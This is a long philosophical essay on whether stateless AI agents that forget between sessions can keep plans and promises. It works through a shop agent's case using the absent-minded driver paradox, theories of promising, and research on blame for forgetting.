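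A capable language model resembles a frictionless deliberator in that it can redo in seconds planning that might take a shop assistant an hour. But it lacks full information. If the shop has connected it to the order database, the agent may notice on Thursday that an order sent on Monday has no delivery confirmation, and decide to check. It would then have reproduced the plan without any record of it. But it could not work out, just by thinking about raincoats, that an earlier session offered Dana a different price, and it could not deduce her allergy from the catalogue. A stateless model can re-derive a plan only if the reasons for it are still in its input or somewhere its tools can reach.

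Frictionless deliberators are also thinking all the time, whereas Thursday's session exists only if something starts it. Their values are assumed to be stable, but if the shop switches to a different model on Wednesday, the new one may conclude that the same order needs no check. Ferrero says that when a person's outlook is going to change massively and irreversibly, she can only deal with her future conduct as she would with someone else's.

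Reconstruction also fails when two plans are equally good. Say Dana's gloves are out of stock, and the agent thinks vinyl and nitrile pairs would be equally good substitutes. In Monday's session it chooses vinyl, and in Thursday's, starting afresh, it chooses nitrile. Under Bratman's norm, a person who remembered the first choice and still thought it well supported would be irrational to switch. Bratman worries that "brute shuffling" between equally good plans undermines a person's ability to govern her own life over time.

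Ferrero disagrees. If Monday's session had already ordered the vinyl pair, that would break the tie and give the agent a reason to stick with vinyl. But if the choice has changed nothing that favours either pair, both are still adequately supported, and he sees nothing irrational in switching. He thinks sticking to the original plan because of effort already spent is like the sunk-cost fallacy. He accepts that a general policy of sticking to plans may be justified, because a *habit* of switching could waste a lot of effort, but that doesn't make each switch irrational.

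Ferrero seems right about the single switch. But his concession about policies matters more to a shop with thousands of customers, some of whom would get contradictory advice on successive days. The concession also suggests that a shop with limited room for notes should make sure to record arbitrary choices, since a later session can't reconstruct them from the reasons.

### Could the norm apply on Monday?

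Ferrero's argument about forgetting has a gap. He denies that the later self is required to have preserved the intention, and concludes that structural rationality contains no constraint against forgetting it. This follows only if the constraint would have to apply to the later self. It might instead apply to the earlier self, who still has the intention and can do something to keep it, such as writing it down.

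In *Continuing on*, Michael Titelbaum makes room for this sort of criticism in the case of belief. He suggests that the ability to preserve one's beliefs may be something like an "executive virtue", which helps a thinker do the rest of her reasoning well. We call character traits virtues or vices even when people can't change them. Similarly, we can judge that something has gone wrong rationally when someone loses her beliefs, even though there may be nothing she can do about it afterward. Whether she could have prevented the loss is a separate question.

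Others would assess the whole period instead of its start or end. Andreou (2023) discusses Sergio Tenenbaum's view that a person may be irrational over a stretch of time without being irrational at any moment during it. Suppose instead that the shop's agent has the plan on file and runs every morning. Each morning it reasonably judges that waiting one more day will make no difference to Dana. After a month nobody has checked, and it is hard to say on which morning the agent went wrong. If Tenenbaum is right, we could find fault with the period from Monday to Thursday even if both sessions were blameless. But that criticism would not tell anyone what to do differently, whereas a norm that applies on Monday would.

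### A driver who knows he will forget

In game theory, an agent has perfect recall if, at every decision, it remembers all its earlier decisions and what it knew when it made them. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott et al., 2023) distinguishes two ways an agent can lack perfect recall. A forgetful agent cannot remember what it observed or decided. An absent-minded agent cannot even remember whether it has already made a decision. Dana's agent would be merely forgetful if Thursday's input showed that it had made a plan on Monday but not what the plan was. With no record at all, it can't tell whether it has dealt with her before, so it is absent-minded.

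The standard example comes from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A man in a bar is planning his drive home along a motorway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), and the second leads home (payoff 4). If he passes both, he has to spend the night at a motel (payoff 1). The exits look the same to him, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other. He knows all this while he is still in the bar.

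He cannot plan to leave at the second exit, because he won't know which one it is. If his plan is always to exit, he gets 0, and if it is always to continue, he gets 1. But he can do better by leaving it to chance. Let p be the probability that he continues at any exit he comes to. He passes both exits with probability p² and gets home with probability p(1 − p), so his expected payoff is

p² + 4p(1 − p) = 4p − 3p².

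The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. He should continue two times out of three, and his expected payoff is then 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3.

Dana's shop could face the same problem. Suppose that asking a customer for a review puts her off on her first visit (payoff 0) and works well on her second (payoff 4), while never asking does no harm (payoff 1). An agent that can't tell the visits apart should ask with probability 1/3 on each visit, for an expected payoff of 4/3. A one-line record of the first visit would let it get 4 every time, a gain of 8/3, which is twice the expected payoff without the record. Piccione and Rubinstein rule out external memory aids by assumption. A shop often makes that assumption true by choosing not to give its agent a memory store.

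### Why the driver wants to change his mind

The trouble starts when the driver reaches an exit and thinks again. Under his plan, he reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three. So three-fifths of the exits he comes to are first exits, and he gives probability 0.6 to being at the first. Now he considers a new value of p, to use here and at any later exit. If he is at the first exit, his expected payoff is 4p − 3p², as before. If he is at the second, it is p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3p. Altogether he expects

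0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p².

His expected payoff at an exit is highest at p = 1/3, where it is 1.8. Keeping to p = 2/3 would give only 1.6, so it looks as though he should change his plan. Yet he knew in the bar that he would reach an exit, and his preferences haven't changed. And if he switches to p = 1/3 whenever he comes to an exit, his expected payoff as calculated in the bar is only 4/3 − 1/3 = 1.

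The new plan isn't stable either, because a driver who continues less often should be more confident that he is at the first exit. Piccione and Rubinstein show that the only stable plan is to continue with probability 4/9. Its expected payoff, calculated at the bar, is about 1.19, still less than 4/3.

The driver's expected payoff rises from 4/3 to 1.6 before he changes anything, which is part of the puzzle. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) shows that such shifts are harmless. Its passenger has no control over the car, which turns off the road with probability 1/2 at each of two identical intersections. At the start, he thinks the car will stay on the road to the end with probability 1/4. At an intersection, he puts the probability at 1/3, although he has learned nothing new. It rises because he might now be at the second intersection, whereas at the start he knew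 he wasn't.

Whether the driver should change his plan is a separate question. In *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), the same three economists argue that there is no paradox, because a driver at one exit can decide only what to do there. He has to take his behaviour at the other exit as given. Suppose that he will continue with probability 2/3 at the other one. If he leaves now, he expects

0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6.

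If he continues now and is at the first exit, he has a one-third chance of 4 and a two-thirds chance of 1 at the next, which is worth 2. If he is at the second exit, he gets 1. So he expects

0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6.

The two options are worth the same, so he would gain nothing by departing from his plan. As *The Forgetful Passenger* puts it, "one should do what one planned to do".

In their reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein accept that this assumption is plausible but deny that it is the only reasonable one. They ask why the driver should think that changing his mind now tells him nothing about what he will do in identical circumstances later. The question has even more force for a language model, because a line of reasoning that makes the model more likely to exit in one call does the same in any other call with the same weights and input.

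Philosophers also dispute the driver's 0.6. *The Absentminded Driver* (Schwarz 2008) connects this number to the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a woman wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss, can't remember any earlier waking, and must say how likely it is that the coin landed heads. "Thirders" say 1/3 and "halfers" say 1/2. Schwarz argues that the driver's paradox arises only for thirders. Piccione and Rubinstein thought the conflict remained under a halfer-like way of assigning probabilities, because they held the driver's belief fixed while he considered new plans. If he recalculates his belief for each plan, the halfer-like method gives every plan the same value at the exit as it had in the bar, and the conflict disappears.

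Wei Dai, in a blog post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, asks why the driver doesn't recompute the best plan from the bar's point of view at each exit and carry it out. He would then continue with probability 2/3 every time, without having to estimate where he is. Dai suggests that economists may have overlooked this method because it seems alien to human beings, and because they weren't thinking of an AI that can modify itself to use any decision theory. If an agent that can rewrite its own standing instructions rethought its plan as the driver did and saved the result, it would replace a policy worth 4/3 with one worth 1.

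### Norms for policies

Piccione and Rubinstein have no firm view on how to resolve the paradox, but they call commitment to the plan that is best in advance "obviously the normative rule of behavior". Aumann and his co-authors reach the same plan. So a norm can apply to an agent that will forget. It applies to the policy the agent chooses before it forgets, and we can criticise a driver who leaves the bar with a bad policy.

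Choosing in advance also solves a problem that separate later selves can't. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a person who makes two choices in a row and forgets the first before making the second. He can get stuck with the worse of two matching pairs of choices, because changing either choice alone doesn't help. An agent's sessions can get stuck in the same way over notes. There is no point in writing notes that no later session will read, or in looking for notes that no earlier session wrote. No single session does better by starting either habit, though all of them would be better off if both were in place. Anthropic's memory tool settles the reading half in advance by automatically instructing the agent to check its memory directory.

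The driver forgets where he is, but he always remembers his plan or can at least work it out again, because he always knows the layout of the road and the payoffs. Thursday's session of Dana's agent, however, has lost the plan. The lesson about policies therefore applies only if the policy is stored somewhere that session can draw on, such as the model's weights or the instructions the shop sends with every call. A general policy of recording plans, or of looking for undelivered orders, can be stored there, but a plan about Dana's parcel that exists only in Monday's working notes cannot guide anyone on Thursday.

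### Agents designed to forget

*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that there are often good reasons to design AI agents that forget, even though computers have plenty of reliable memory. The first programs to beat the best humans at no-limit Texas hold'em poker saved computing effort by forgetting unimportant parts of the past, which let them model the present in more detail. A team whose members can't communicate freely acts like one agent that keeps forgetting, and so do several copies of one model that don't share information. Developers may also test an agent in a simulation and then deploy it with no memory of how it behaved there.

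An agent may also lack memory for privacy reasons. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer gives the example of an AI driving assistant that takes over when the human driver makes a serious mistake. To respond well, it has to judge how good the driver is in general, but it isn't allowed to store information about the driver. It can still infer something from the fact that it had to take over. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all drivers make one serious mistake a year and the other half make nine. Nine out of ten takeovers then involve a bad driver, so each time the assistant takes over, it should think it 90% likely that the driver is a bad one. Its designers can work this out beforehand and build in a suitably cautious response. But the assistant can't plan to be more careful with this particular driver next time, and it would make little sense to call it irrational for that, since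 its designers ruled out such plans to protect the driver's privacy.

A good policy for a forgetful agent can also look strange when viewed one decision at a time. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) describes a recommendation system that runs on many people's phones and is out of touch with its operator for a day at a time. If every phone showed the same content, the operator would learn very little about what people like, so it is better for each phone to choose at random. By contrast, an agent acting alone with perfect recall never strictly needs to randomise. Someone who looked at a single phone might think its choice arbitrary, because the reason for it is clear only from the whole policy.

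However, finding the best policy may be difficult. Tewolde and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard for agents with imperfect recall, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. Efficient methods exist for an agent acting alone with perfect recall. It would therefore often be unreasonable to require whoever sets up a forgetful agent to find the best possible policy, but they can easily see that an agent with no way of keeping plans shouldn't rely on them.

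An organisation could choose the policy for its agents. Piccione and Rubinstein mention an older interpretation of imperfect recall, due to John Isbell, in which the decision-maker is an organisation whose agents share the same interests but act at different times, each following its instructions. The organisation may "forget" because its agents can't communicate, or because it has to keep their instructions simple. This describes Dana's shop fairly well. If the shop runs one session each morning and tells every session to look for orders that are more than three days old and have no delivery confirmation, a session will check on her parcel without any session having to remember a plan. Monday's session could not have arranged this just by deciding to check, because a decision that stays in one session gives no instructions to the next.

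## Does a forgotten promise still bind?

The promise about the raincoat differs from the allergy and the delivery check because Dana can demand that the agent keep it. If a shop assistant told her on Monday that he would hold the price until Friday, then charged her more on Thursday, she would say he had broken his promise. If he said he forgot, she might accept that he hadn't cheated her on purpose, but she would still want the lower price. Leaving aside whether an AI system can promise, we can treat the agent as a promisor with an extremely bad memory.

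Dana might mean that the promise still held on Thursday, that the assistant was to blame for breaking it, or that he now owes her something. Some of these claims can be true when others are false. A man who falls into a coma on the way to a wedding he promised to attend is not to blame for missing it. It is debatable whether he still had an obligation to turn up, but his friends would expect him to express regret when he woke.

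### What a promise creates

We owe most moral duties, such as the duty not to injure people, to everyone, whether we like it or not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) explains that we take on the duty to keep a promise voluntarily and owe it only to the promisee. On most accounts, the promisee must accept the promise, or at least not reject it. The promisee can also release the promisor. Thomas Hobbes concluded from this that nobody can bind himself by a promise to himself, because "he that can bind, can release", though some philosophers disagree. If Hobbes is right, this would explain why the agent needed nobody's permission to drop its private plan to check the delivery.

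It is widely accepted that promises create pro tanto obligations, which a more important duty can override (Liberman 2020). If the manufacturer recalled the raincoat because its lining was toxic, the shop should not sell it to Dana at any price. But forgetting the promise doesn't give the agent anything more important to do on Thursday, and it doesn't release the agent from the promise, since only Dana can do that. If forgetting ends the obligation, it must do so in some other way.

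### Three theories of promising

On practice theories, promising is a social institution with rules, a little like a game. In John Rawls's version, anyone who says "I promise to do X" in the appropriate circumstances must do X unless certain excusing conditions apply. Someone who enjoys the benefits of a just practice and then ignores its rules is free-riding. Rawls says little about what the excusing conditions are, so a practice could include forgetting among them. But that would be a poor practice, because a promise that lapsed whenever the promisor forgot it would be of little use to a customer deciding whether she can safely wait until Friday.

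On expectation theories, breaking a promise is wrong because the promisor created an expectation and then betrayed it. T. M. Scanlon's Principle F, slightly simplified, applies when A voluntarily and intentionally leads B to expect that A will do X, knows that B wants this assurance, and acts to provide it, with good reason to believe he has succeeded. Both must also know all this about each other. A must then do X unless B releases him or he has a special justification. These conditions concern what happens when A gives the assurance, so if an agent met them on Monday, it need not remember the promise on Friday for the principle to apply.

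Forgetting also causes trouble for this theory when the promisee expects it. Scanlon discusses a "Profligate Pal" who has broken so many promises that nobody expects him to keep the next one. Dana likewise wouldn't expect the agent to keep its promise if she knew that it forgot everything when the chat closed. An expectation theorist would then have to deny that the agent has an obligation or find another source for it. Denying it would be odd, because a shop could weaken its promises by becoming notorious for forgetting them. Judith Jarvis Thomson's version of the theory takes a promise to be an invitation to rely on the promisor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, views like hers also require the promisee to suffer some loss before she counts as wronged. Dana would meet that condition if she had passed up a cheaper raincoat elsewhere on Tuesday.

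Normative-power theories avoid the problem. In these theories, people can create obligations directly by promising, much as an owner can give someone permission to enter a house. David Owens argues that a promise gives the promisee authority over what the promisor does, and that people often want this authority for its own sake. On this view, Dana would have a right to Monday's price until Friday, whether or not she expected to get it and whether or not the agent remembered.

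Joseph Raz adds that a promise gives the promisor a reason to do what he promised and a second reason, which he calls exclusionary, to disregard most considerations against doing it. The new list price is one of the considerations that the promise should have excluded on Thursday. A session with no record of the promise cannot disregard the list price for that reason, but the reason may still exist.

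So each theory can count a forgotten promise as binding. They disagree mainly about a customer who never counted on it, and Dana did.

### When the promisor can no longer deliver

Someone might object that Thursday's session had no way of keeping a promise it knew nothing about. Many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can". Carr rejects this for beliefs, as we saw, but as a principle about moral duties it has distinguished support. Henne, Chituc and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Refutation of 'Ought' Implies 'Can'*, list Kant, Sidgwick, Moore and Parfit among those who hold it. Vranas (2018), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can Obey*, states it with a time attached. If an agent has an obligation at time t to do X, then at t the agent can do X:

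Oₜ(X) → Canₜ(X).

Vranas describes Paul, who was wealthy when he promised to buy his daughter an apartment in Manhattan. He has since gambled his money away, is heavily in debt, and nobody will lend to him. Vranas believes Paul is no longer obligated to buy the apartment, because he can't.

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's best-known counterexample to the principle that "ought" implies "can" also involves a promise. At noon, Adams promises to meet Brown at six. At five he goes to a cinema that is 65 minutes from the meeting place, so he can no longer get there on time. If the principle is true, Adams is no longer obliged to be there at six. Yet if Adams phones from the cinema at six, Brown can naturally say that Adams ought to be at the meeting place now. A defender of the principle will answer that the obligation expired at five, and that Adams did wrong by making himself unable to fulfil it.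 An opponent will say that the obligation lasted until six and that Adams broke it then.

Surveys of how people use "ought" may not settle whether "ought" implies "can". Henne and colleagues argue against the principle on experimental grounds, but most of its defenders take it to be true because of what the two words mean. Vranas had already pointed out in *I Ought, Therefore I Can* (2007) that one concept can entail another without this being obvious, so people may need to think before they see the connection. Bradley (2024) examines the argument that because inability seems to excuse people, perhaps they had no obligation. That inference is shaky, because an excuse might remove the blame but not the obligation. Bradley thinks the principle holds in some contexts and fails in others.

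For Dana, it matters more when the agent lost the ability to keep its promise. If the shop had given it a memory store and a tool for setting prices, it could have recorded the promise and arranged the discount on Monday, so an obligation at that point is consistent with the principle. By letting the session end without doing either, the agent made itself unable to keep its promise, as Adams did when he went to the cinema.

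If the shop had given the agent nowhere to store the promise and no pricing tool, the agent could never have held the price. On Vranas's principle, it never had an obligation to hold it, even while it was writing the promise. But the agent still acted wrongly on Monday, whatever happened afterwards, because it led Dana to count on something it couldn't deliver. Dana can complain about that even if the principle is right. Someone who rejects the principle can add that the agent also broke a binding promise on Thursday.

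We also need to know what "can" means for someone who has forgotten. Bernecker (2018), in *On the Blameworthiness of Forgetting*, distinguishes memories that have decayed from those that other learning has made temporarily inaccessible, which the right cue may bring back. A man who forgets his promise to stop at the supermarket can still drive back, and seeing an empty fridge may be enough to remind him. The principle therefore does little to free ordinary forgetful people from their promises.

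No cue could have helped the agent recall the price promise in Thursday's session, because the session's input contained no trace of it. The agent could have given Monday's price only by a lucky guess, but it could have asked Dana whether the shop had already quoted her a price.

### Blame for what one cannot help forgetting

On the usual account of moral responsibility, we can blame someone for an action only if she had control over it and was aware of what she was doing. Forgetting seems to meet neither condition. Bernecker points out that people have more control over forgetting than they suppose. In one experiment he describes, participants told to forget recalled about 24% fewer personal events from the previous week than those told to remember. But most forgetting is unintentional, and he discusses three ways to explain how someone could still be to blame for it.

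The tracing account bases blame for forgetting on an earlier fault. A man who forgets his partner's birthday for the first time is less blameworthy than one who has done so repeatedly, because the second man knew, or could have known, that he tends to forget birthdays, and he failed to set a reminder while he still remembered. Philosophers call such a failure a "benighting act", meaning one that leaves a person ignorant later.

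Bernecker thinks the tracing account cannot explain every case. In one example, Jill takes her baby along to collect her son from school on a hot day because the babysitter has cancelled. The errand normally takes a few minutes, so she leaves the baby asleep in the car. An unexpected dispute at the school keeps her for hours, and she forgets the baby, who collapses from the heat. We might blame Jill for leaving the baby there at all, or for not setting an alarm. But if she had never forgotten anything important before, she had no good reason to distrust her memory, and the tracing account doesn't explain why she would be to blame for the forgetting itself.

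Another approach relaxes the awareness condition, so that Jill is blameworthy if a rational person in her situation would have remembered. But it is hard to say how much a rational person would remember. Bernecker agrees with Williamson that unintentional forgetting isn't irrational, and he sees no precise way to specify how hard a rational person would search her memory. He objects that even Jill's case has no definite answer under this approach.

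Attributionists drop both conditions. They blame people for behaviour that expresses their attitudes towards others, even behaviour they didn't choose. On their view, a man is to blame for forgetting his partner's birthday if he forgot because he doesn't much care about her. Reiheld (2010), in *Rightly or for Ill*, likewise makes the moral worth of remembering and forgetting depend partly on how much moral concern a person has. But devoted people forget too, and Bernecker objects that attributionists may be tempted to invent a flaw in a loving dog owner's character to blame her for the one time she left her dog in a hot car.

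Tracing fits Dana's case best, provided that something on Monday indicated that the session would leave no record. The rational-person test gives an odd result when we apply it to Thursday, since even a perfectly rational agent couldn't have recovered a promise missing from its input. Attributionism is also hard to apply. Thursday's session had no information that Dana had ever visited the shop, so it didn't forget her out of a lack of care.

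Clarke, in *Accounting for Failure*, argues instead that people can be to blame for failing to do something that was easy for them, given their capacities, even if they meant well and had done nothing wrong beforehand. One of his examples is Bob, whose dog has behaved aggressively towards other dogs. When Bob's eight-year-old son offers to walk the dog, Bob is so pleased that he doesn't think of its past aggression. The dog gets loose and badly bites a neighbour. Clarke considers Bob blameworthy because he had the information and a normal capacity to use it. Forgetting may rule out malice, but Clarke denies that it is an excuse.

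This works only if the person had the capacity and failed to use it. Research on prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later, gives some reason to doubt that people control it as directly as such a view requires. Clarke accepts that stress or fatigue can block a capacity and at least partly excuse the person. Thursday's session is a more extreme case because it had no capacity to recall Monday, so Clarke's view gives us no reason to blame it.

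### What the promisor owes afterwards

Clarke also discusses Julie Tannenbaum's view that some people merely fail morally. A well-meaning person who forgets an obligation through a simple lapse has not fulfilled it, but Tannenbaum holds that she hasn't violated it or acted wrongly, and that she is responsible without being blameworthy. Clarke replies that the people she let down had a claim on her, so she wronged them by failing to meet it, and therefore acted wrongly.

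Tannenbaum and Clarke disagree less about what should happen next. Tannenbaum accepts that a forgetful promisor may have to make amends, and Clarke thinks the promisor should ask for forgiveness when the harm is serious. So we can decide that he should put things right without first settling whether he is blameworthy. In the raincoat case, this might mean apologizing to Dana and either selling her the coat at Monday's price or, if she has already paid, refunding the difference. Paul can't buy his daughter an apartment, but he can tell her so promptly, before she gives up her lease.

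### A duty to take precautions

A promisor who has good reason to think she won't remember her promise unaided should write it down where she will find it in time, or arrange for someone or something to remind her. On Monday she can still keep the promise, so even on Vranas's principle she can have an obligation to keep it. People who ought to do something normally ought to take the steps it requires, and keeping the promise on Friday requires her to know about it then. If she can't arrange a record or a reminder, she shouldn't make the promise.

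Scanlon's principle also supports this conclusion. An honest promisor offers assurance because she believes she will keep her promise. If she expects to forget by Friday and does nothing about it, she is asking Dana to believe something she has no good reason to believe herself.

How much trouble she should take depends on what is at stake. Bernecker says that a precaution good enough for a friend's birthday may not be good enough where someone could die, and that we owe more to people we have made promises to. But a precaution often takes so little effort that it is worth taking even when the stakes are low. Suppose the agent has a 90% chance of losing the promise without a note and a 5% chance with one, and the difference in price is $20. A note then saves Dana $17 on average and takes a few seconds to write.

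A promisor can also promise less. The agent could have offered to match the price if Dana reminded it on Thursday. If she agreed, she would have taken on part of the job of remembering. Better still, if the shop allowed it, the agent could have sent her a discount code that expired on Friday. She would then have had the record herself, and the agent wouldn't have needed to remember anything.

The duty applies only to someone who knows, or should know, that they are likely to forget. Someone who has never missed a birthday, for example, has no special reason to keep a diary. If the shop's instructions tell the agent that each chat starts empty, the agent has enough warning. If they don't, it may still have learned in training that systems like it often start afresh, and it would do better to check before promising anything about Friday. Whether the shop or anyone else shares this duty is a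 separate question.

Taking precautions doesn't guarantee success. If the agent records the promise properly and a fault deletes the entry overnight, the agent has done what it should have done and we have little reason to blame it, even though Dana still hasn't got her price.

### How people judge forgetful promisors

In *Responsibility for Forgetting* (2019), Murray, Murray and colleagues tested how people blame someone who forgets. Online participants each read a short story about a man called Randy. In two of the studies, he tells his wife that he will buy ingredients for a friend's birthday cake on his way home. Then he gets a phone call, becomes lost in thought and drives past the shop. The researchers varied how much he cared about the errand and how stressful the call was. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much he was at fault, how much his wife should blame him and how guilty he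 should feel.

| Study | Participants | What Randy forgets | Effect of stress on blame | Effect of care on blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 281 | Cake ingredients | 0.048 | 0.033 |
| 2 | 399 | Cake ingredients, in a clearer story | 0.152 | 0.034 |
| 3 | 387 | A travel form for work | 0.360 | 0.003 (not significant) |

The table reports effects as partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that one factor explains after setting aside what the other explains. Stress lowered blame in all three studies, but participants still held Randy at least somewhat responsible. Caring more about the errand lowered blame only a little. The paper's abstract says care made no difference, which is slightly too strong, since care had small effects in the first two studies and on ratings of guilt and moral responsibility in the third.

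Clarke uses these results against Matthew Talbert's suggestion that we blame forgetful people because we mistakenly see disrespect in what they did. Participants could tell when Randy cared, and they blamed him anyway. The large effect of stress in the third study is harder to interpret. In the stressful version, Randy learns that his father is in hospital with severe chest pain, while in the other he has a spare football ticket to get rid of. Some participants may have thought that worry had made him forget the form and also that he had something more important to do than fill it in.

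People may not blame someone less for forgetting a promise just because he is generally forgetful. In *The Catch-22 Of Forgetfulness*, Irving, Murray and colleagues told 240 participants that Randy had burned a cake he promised to bake for a friend. When he could easily have turned his thoughts back to the oven, average blame was 5.26 out of 7 if he was a forgetful person and 4.93 if he was conscientious. When his mind was racing and he couldn't, the averages were 3.84 and 3.55. Participants clearly blamed him more when he could control his thoughts, but the difference between the forgetful and conscientious versions was not statistically significant. A second study of 255 people, about a missed bus stop, had the same pattern.

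Further studies suggested that participants treated the man's forgetfulness both as a character flaw, which increased blame, and as a sign that he had less control, which reduced it. The two effects roughly cancelled out. The cake story doesn't mention a kitchen timer, so it doesn't test whether people would forgive a forgetful man who had set one.

Stanley and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Forgetting and blame*, come closer to that question. In seven preregistered experiments with 6,181 participants in total, they compared how people judge failures that someone attributes to forgetting with how they judge other failures. Participants usually blamed people more when they said they had forgotten. They tended to think that the person could and should have prevented the failure, and this belief statistically accounted for the extra blame, which in turn affected their judgments about compensation.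 Forgetting reduced blame only when the failure seemed harder to prevent, because the person had tried to remember or had a cognitive impairment.

These experiments measure what people think, and people may be wrong. But participants were more forgiving of someone who had tried to remember, which fits the precautionary duty well. The results also suggest that a shop would be unwise to have its agent tell Dana that it forgot. If people judge agents as they judge each other, which these studies didn't test, she may well conclude that somebody could have prevented the lapse.

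### People who cannot form new memories

A person with severe amnesia after a brain injury may keep her vocabulary, skills and many of her old memories, yet retain almost nothing new once her attention moves elsewhere. An agent with fixed weights and no memory store is in a somewhat similar position. With help, the person can still make promises. She might agree to phone her sister on Friday, write this in a notebook with the date, and set an alarm to remind her to check it. On Friday, she may not remember promising anything and may have to trust her own handwriting. It would still be strange to say that the promise had lapsed.

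In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and looks up a museum's address in a notebook he always carries. They argue that the notebook does for him what memory does for other people, partly because it is reliably at hand and he trusts it automatically. On a view like theirs, a promisor with a good notebook hasn't really forgotten. A stateless agent may not meet these conditions even if it has a memory store, because the shop can detach the store or rewrite its entries.

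The notebook also has to record releases from promises. If her sister says on Wednesday that she needn't phone, and nobody writes this down, the woman will keep a promise that no longer binds her. That does little harm with a phone call, but it could be expensive if she had promised to sell her car. Someone who is unaware of her amnesia may need a carer to write the entry and prompt her. We would then not expect her to take the precautions alone, and would be much less inclined to blame her if they failed. Participants in the experiments by Stanley and Sinnott-Armstrong made a similar allowance for cognitive impairment.

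The same allowance may not suit Dana's agent, because its forgetting has a different origin. Nobody designed the woman's amnesia, and her family would cure it if they could. The agent starts each session with no memory of earlier ones because other people built it that way, and the shop could probably change this by attaching a memory store. Bernecker holds that memory loss can reduce someone's responsibility if he lost his memory through no fault of his own, but not if he took a forgetting pill before doing wrong. The agent fits neither case, because other people, not the agent, chose that it would forget.

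A closer comparison is an employer who slipped such a pill into an assistant's coffee every evening and sent him back to the counter each morning. We wouldn't blame the assistant for forgetting what he had told Dana, but we wouldn't accept his amnesia as the employer's excuse either. The employer might have had a decent motive, such as protecting customers' medical details, but he could still have told the assistant not to promise anything beyond closing time.

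## Can an AI system take on an obligation at all?

So far we have assumed that Dana's agent can make promises but forgets them. If an AI system can't owe anyone anything, the agent never had any obligations that it could forget. Giving it a memory store would improve the shop's records but wouldn't make the agent a promisor.

### What a successful promise requires

Promising is a speech act, something people do by saying something. The philosopher John Searle set out conditions for promising successfully, which Ogleznev lists in *Is Searlean Insincere Promise a Speech Act?* The speaker must say that he will do something in the future. The hearer must want him to do it, and the speaker must believe that she does. It must not be obvious to both of them that he would do it anyway. He must also intend to do it, which Searle calls the sincerity condition. Finally, he must intend his words to obligate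 him to do it. Searle calls this the essential condition and takes it to be part of the definition of promising.

*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) draws a further requirement from Searle's work: the speaker must be able to perform the act.

| Condition | In Dana's case | Does statelessness threaten it? |
|---|---|---|
| The hearer wants the act, which isn't going to happen anyway | Dana wants Monday's price, and the shop may raise it | No |
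| Ability | Something must give her Monday's price if she orders by Friday | Yes, unless the agent arranges this on Monday |
| Intention | On Monday, the agent must intend to hold the price | Only indirectly |
| Undertaking an obligation | The agent must mean its words to bind it | No |

An AI agent's abilities depend on how the operator deploys it. Tang and colleagues consider its tools and whether it can act after its turn ends, schedule later actions, keep memory across sessions, and create obligations for other people. They call a promise an empty commitment if none of these could ever fulfill it. Such a promise is empty from the moment the agent makes it, whatever happens later. Memory is only one of these abilities, and the agent could have sent Dana the discount code on Monday without it.

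The intention to keep a promise is also formed when the promise is made. A man who forgets his promise on Thursday may have fully intended on Monday to keep it. Likewise, if a language model can have intentions at all, it can have them during a session even if it forgets them afterward. Statelessness matters here only in the way it did for Ferrero's plans, by giving the agent little reason to expect that it will cooperate later. A note in a memory store could supply that reason, but it couldn't make a system capable of having intentions.

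Searle counts a promise as a promise even if the speaker doesn't intend to keep it. This seems right, since otherwise a swindler could escape his obligations by proving that he never meant to fulfill them. Ogleznev argues that an utterance made without the intention to keep it is not a promise. If Searle is right, an AI agent's lack of intentions wouldn't by itself free it from obligation.

That leaves the essential condition, which requires something that can bind itself. Whether an AI system can do so doesn't seem to depend on storage. Something must also still owe on Friday what Monday's session promised, and which part of the system that could be is a separate question.

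### Words that bind nobody

The simplest answer is that the agent isn't the kind of thing that can make a promise, so nobody made Dana one. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) defends a similar view about apologies. A full apology includes a promise not to do the same thing again.

In one of their examples, a user began a conversation by telling Microsoft's Copilot that an answer it had given "the other day" was wrong and had cost the user $130. Copilot had no record of that answer, but it replied that it was really sorry and wanted to help make things right, then asked what the topic had been. If Dana complained on Thursday about a broken promise, her agent could easily produce a similar apology, and it might do so just as readily if nobody had promised her anything.

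Part of their case is about language. Many philosophers think that sincere speech requires beliefs and an intention to communicate, and Magnus and colleagues think chatbots have neither. But in *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) think the models behind advanced chatbots probably have representations that are at least somewhat like beliefs. Magnus and colleagues reply that even this wouldn't be enough, because apologies need first-person attitudes. A model writes "I" because people do so throughout its training text, but echoing someone's "I am angry" doesn't make you believe that you are angry. The same argument would apply to "I will hold the price", since someone making a promise has to regard the obligation as her own.

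They also argue that chatbots lack moral agency. An apology repairs a relationship between two parties who recognise each other as accountable and can deliberately change how they behave. They note here that many chatbots lack memory, but add that even if a chatbot did better after apologising, this wouldn't show that its apology had expressed a change of heart, so having memory wouldn't change their conclusion.

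Not all of this carries over to promises. An apology without remorse is a poor one, but a shop assistant who promises a price in a foul mood is still bound by it. Magnus and colleagues also discuss the idea that we can usefully pretend that chatbots make assertions, much as we pretend that there is a hunter called Orion in the sky to point out a star. They object that we learn nothing about the world beyond the chatbot by pretending it is sorry. But we might learn something by pretending it has made a promise. If the shop's software reliably recorded price holds and applied them at the till, Dana could learn from the agent's words what she was going to pay. Memory would make the pretence more useful, but Dana would still have only a good forecast, which gives her no claim against anyone if it turns out wrong.

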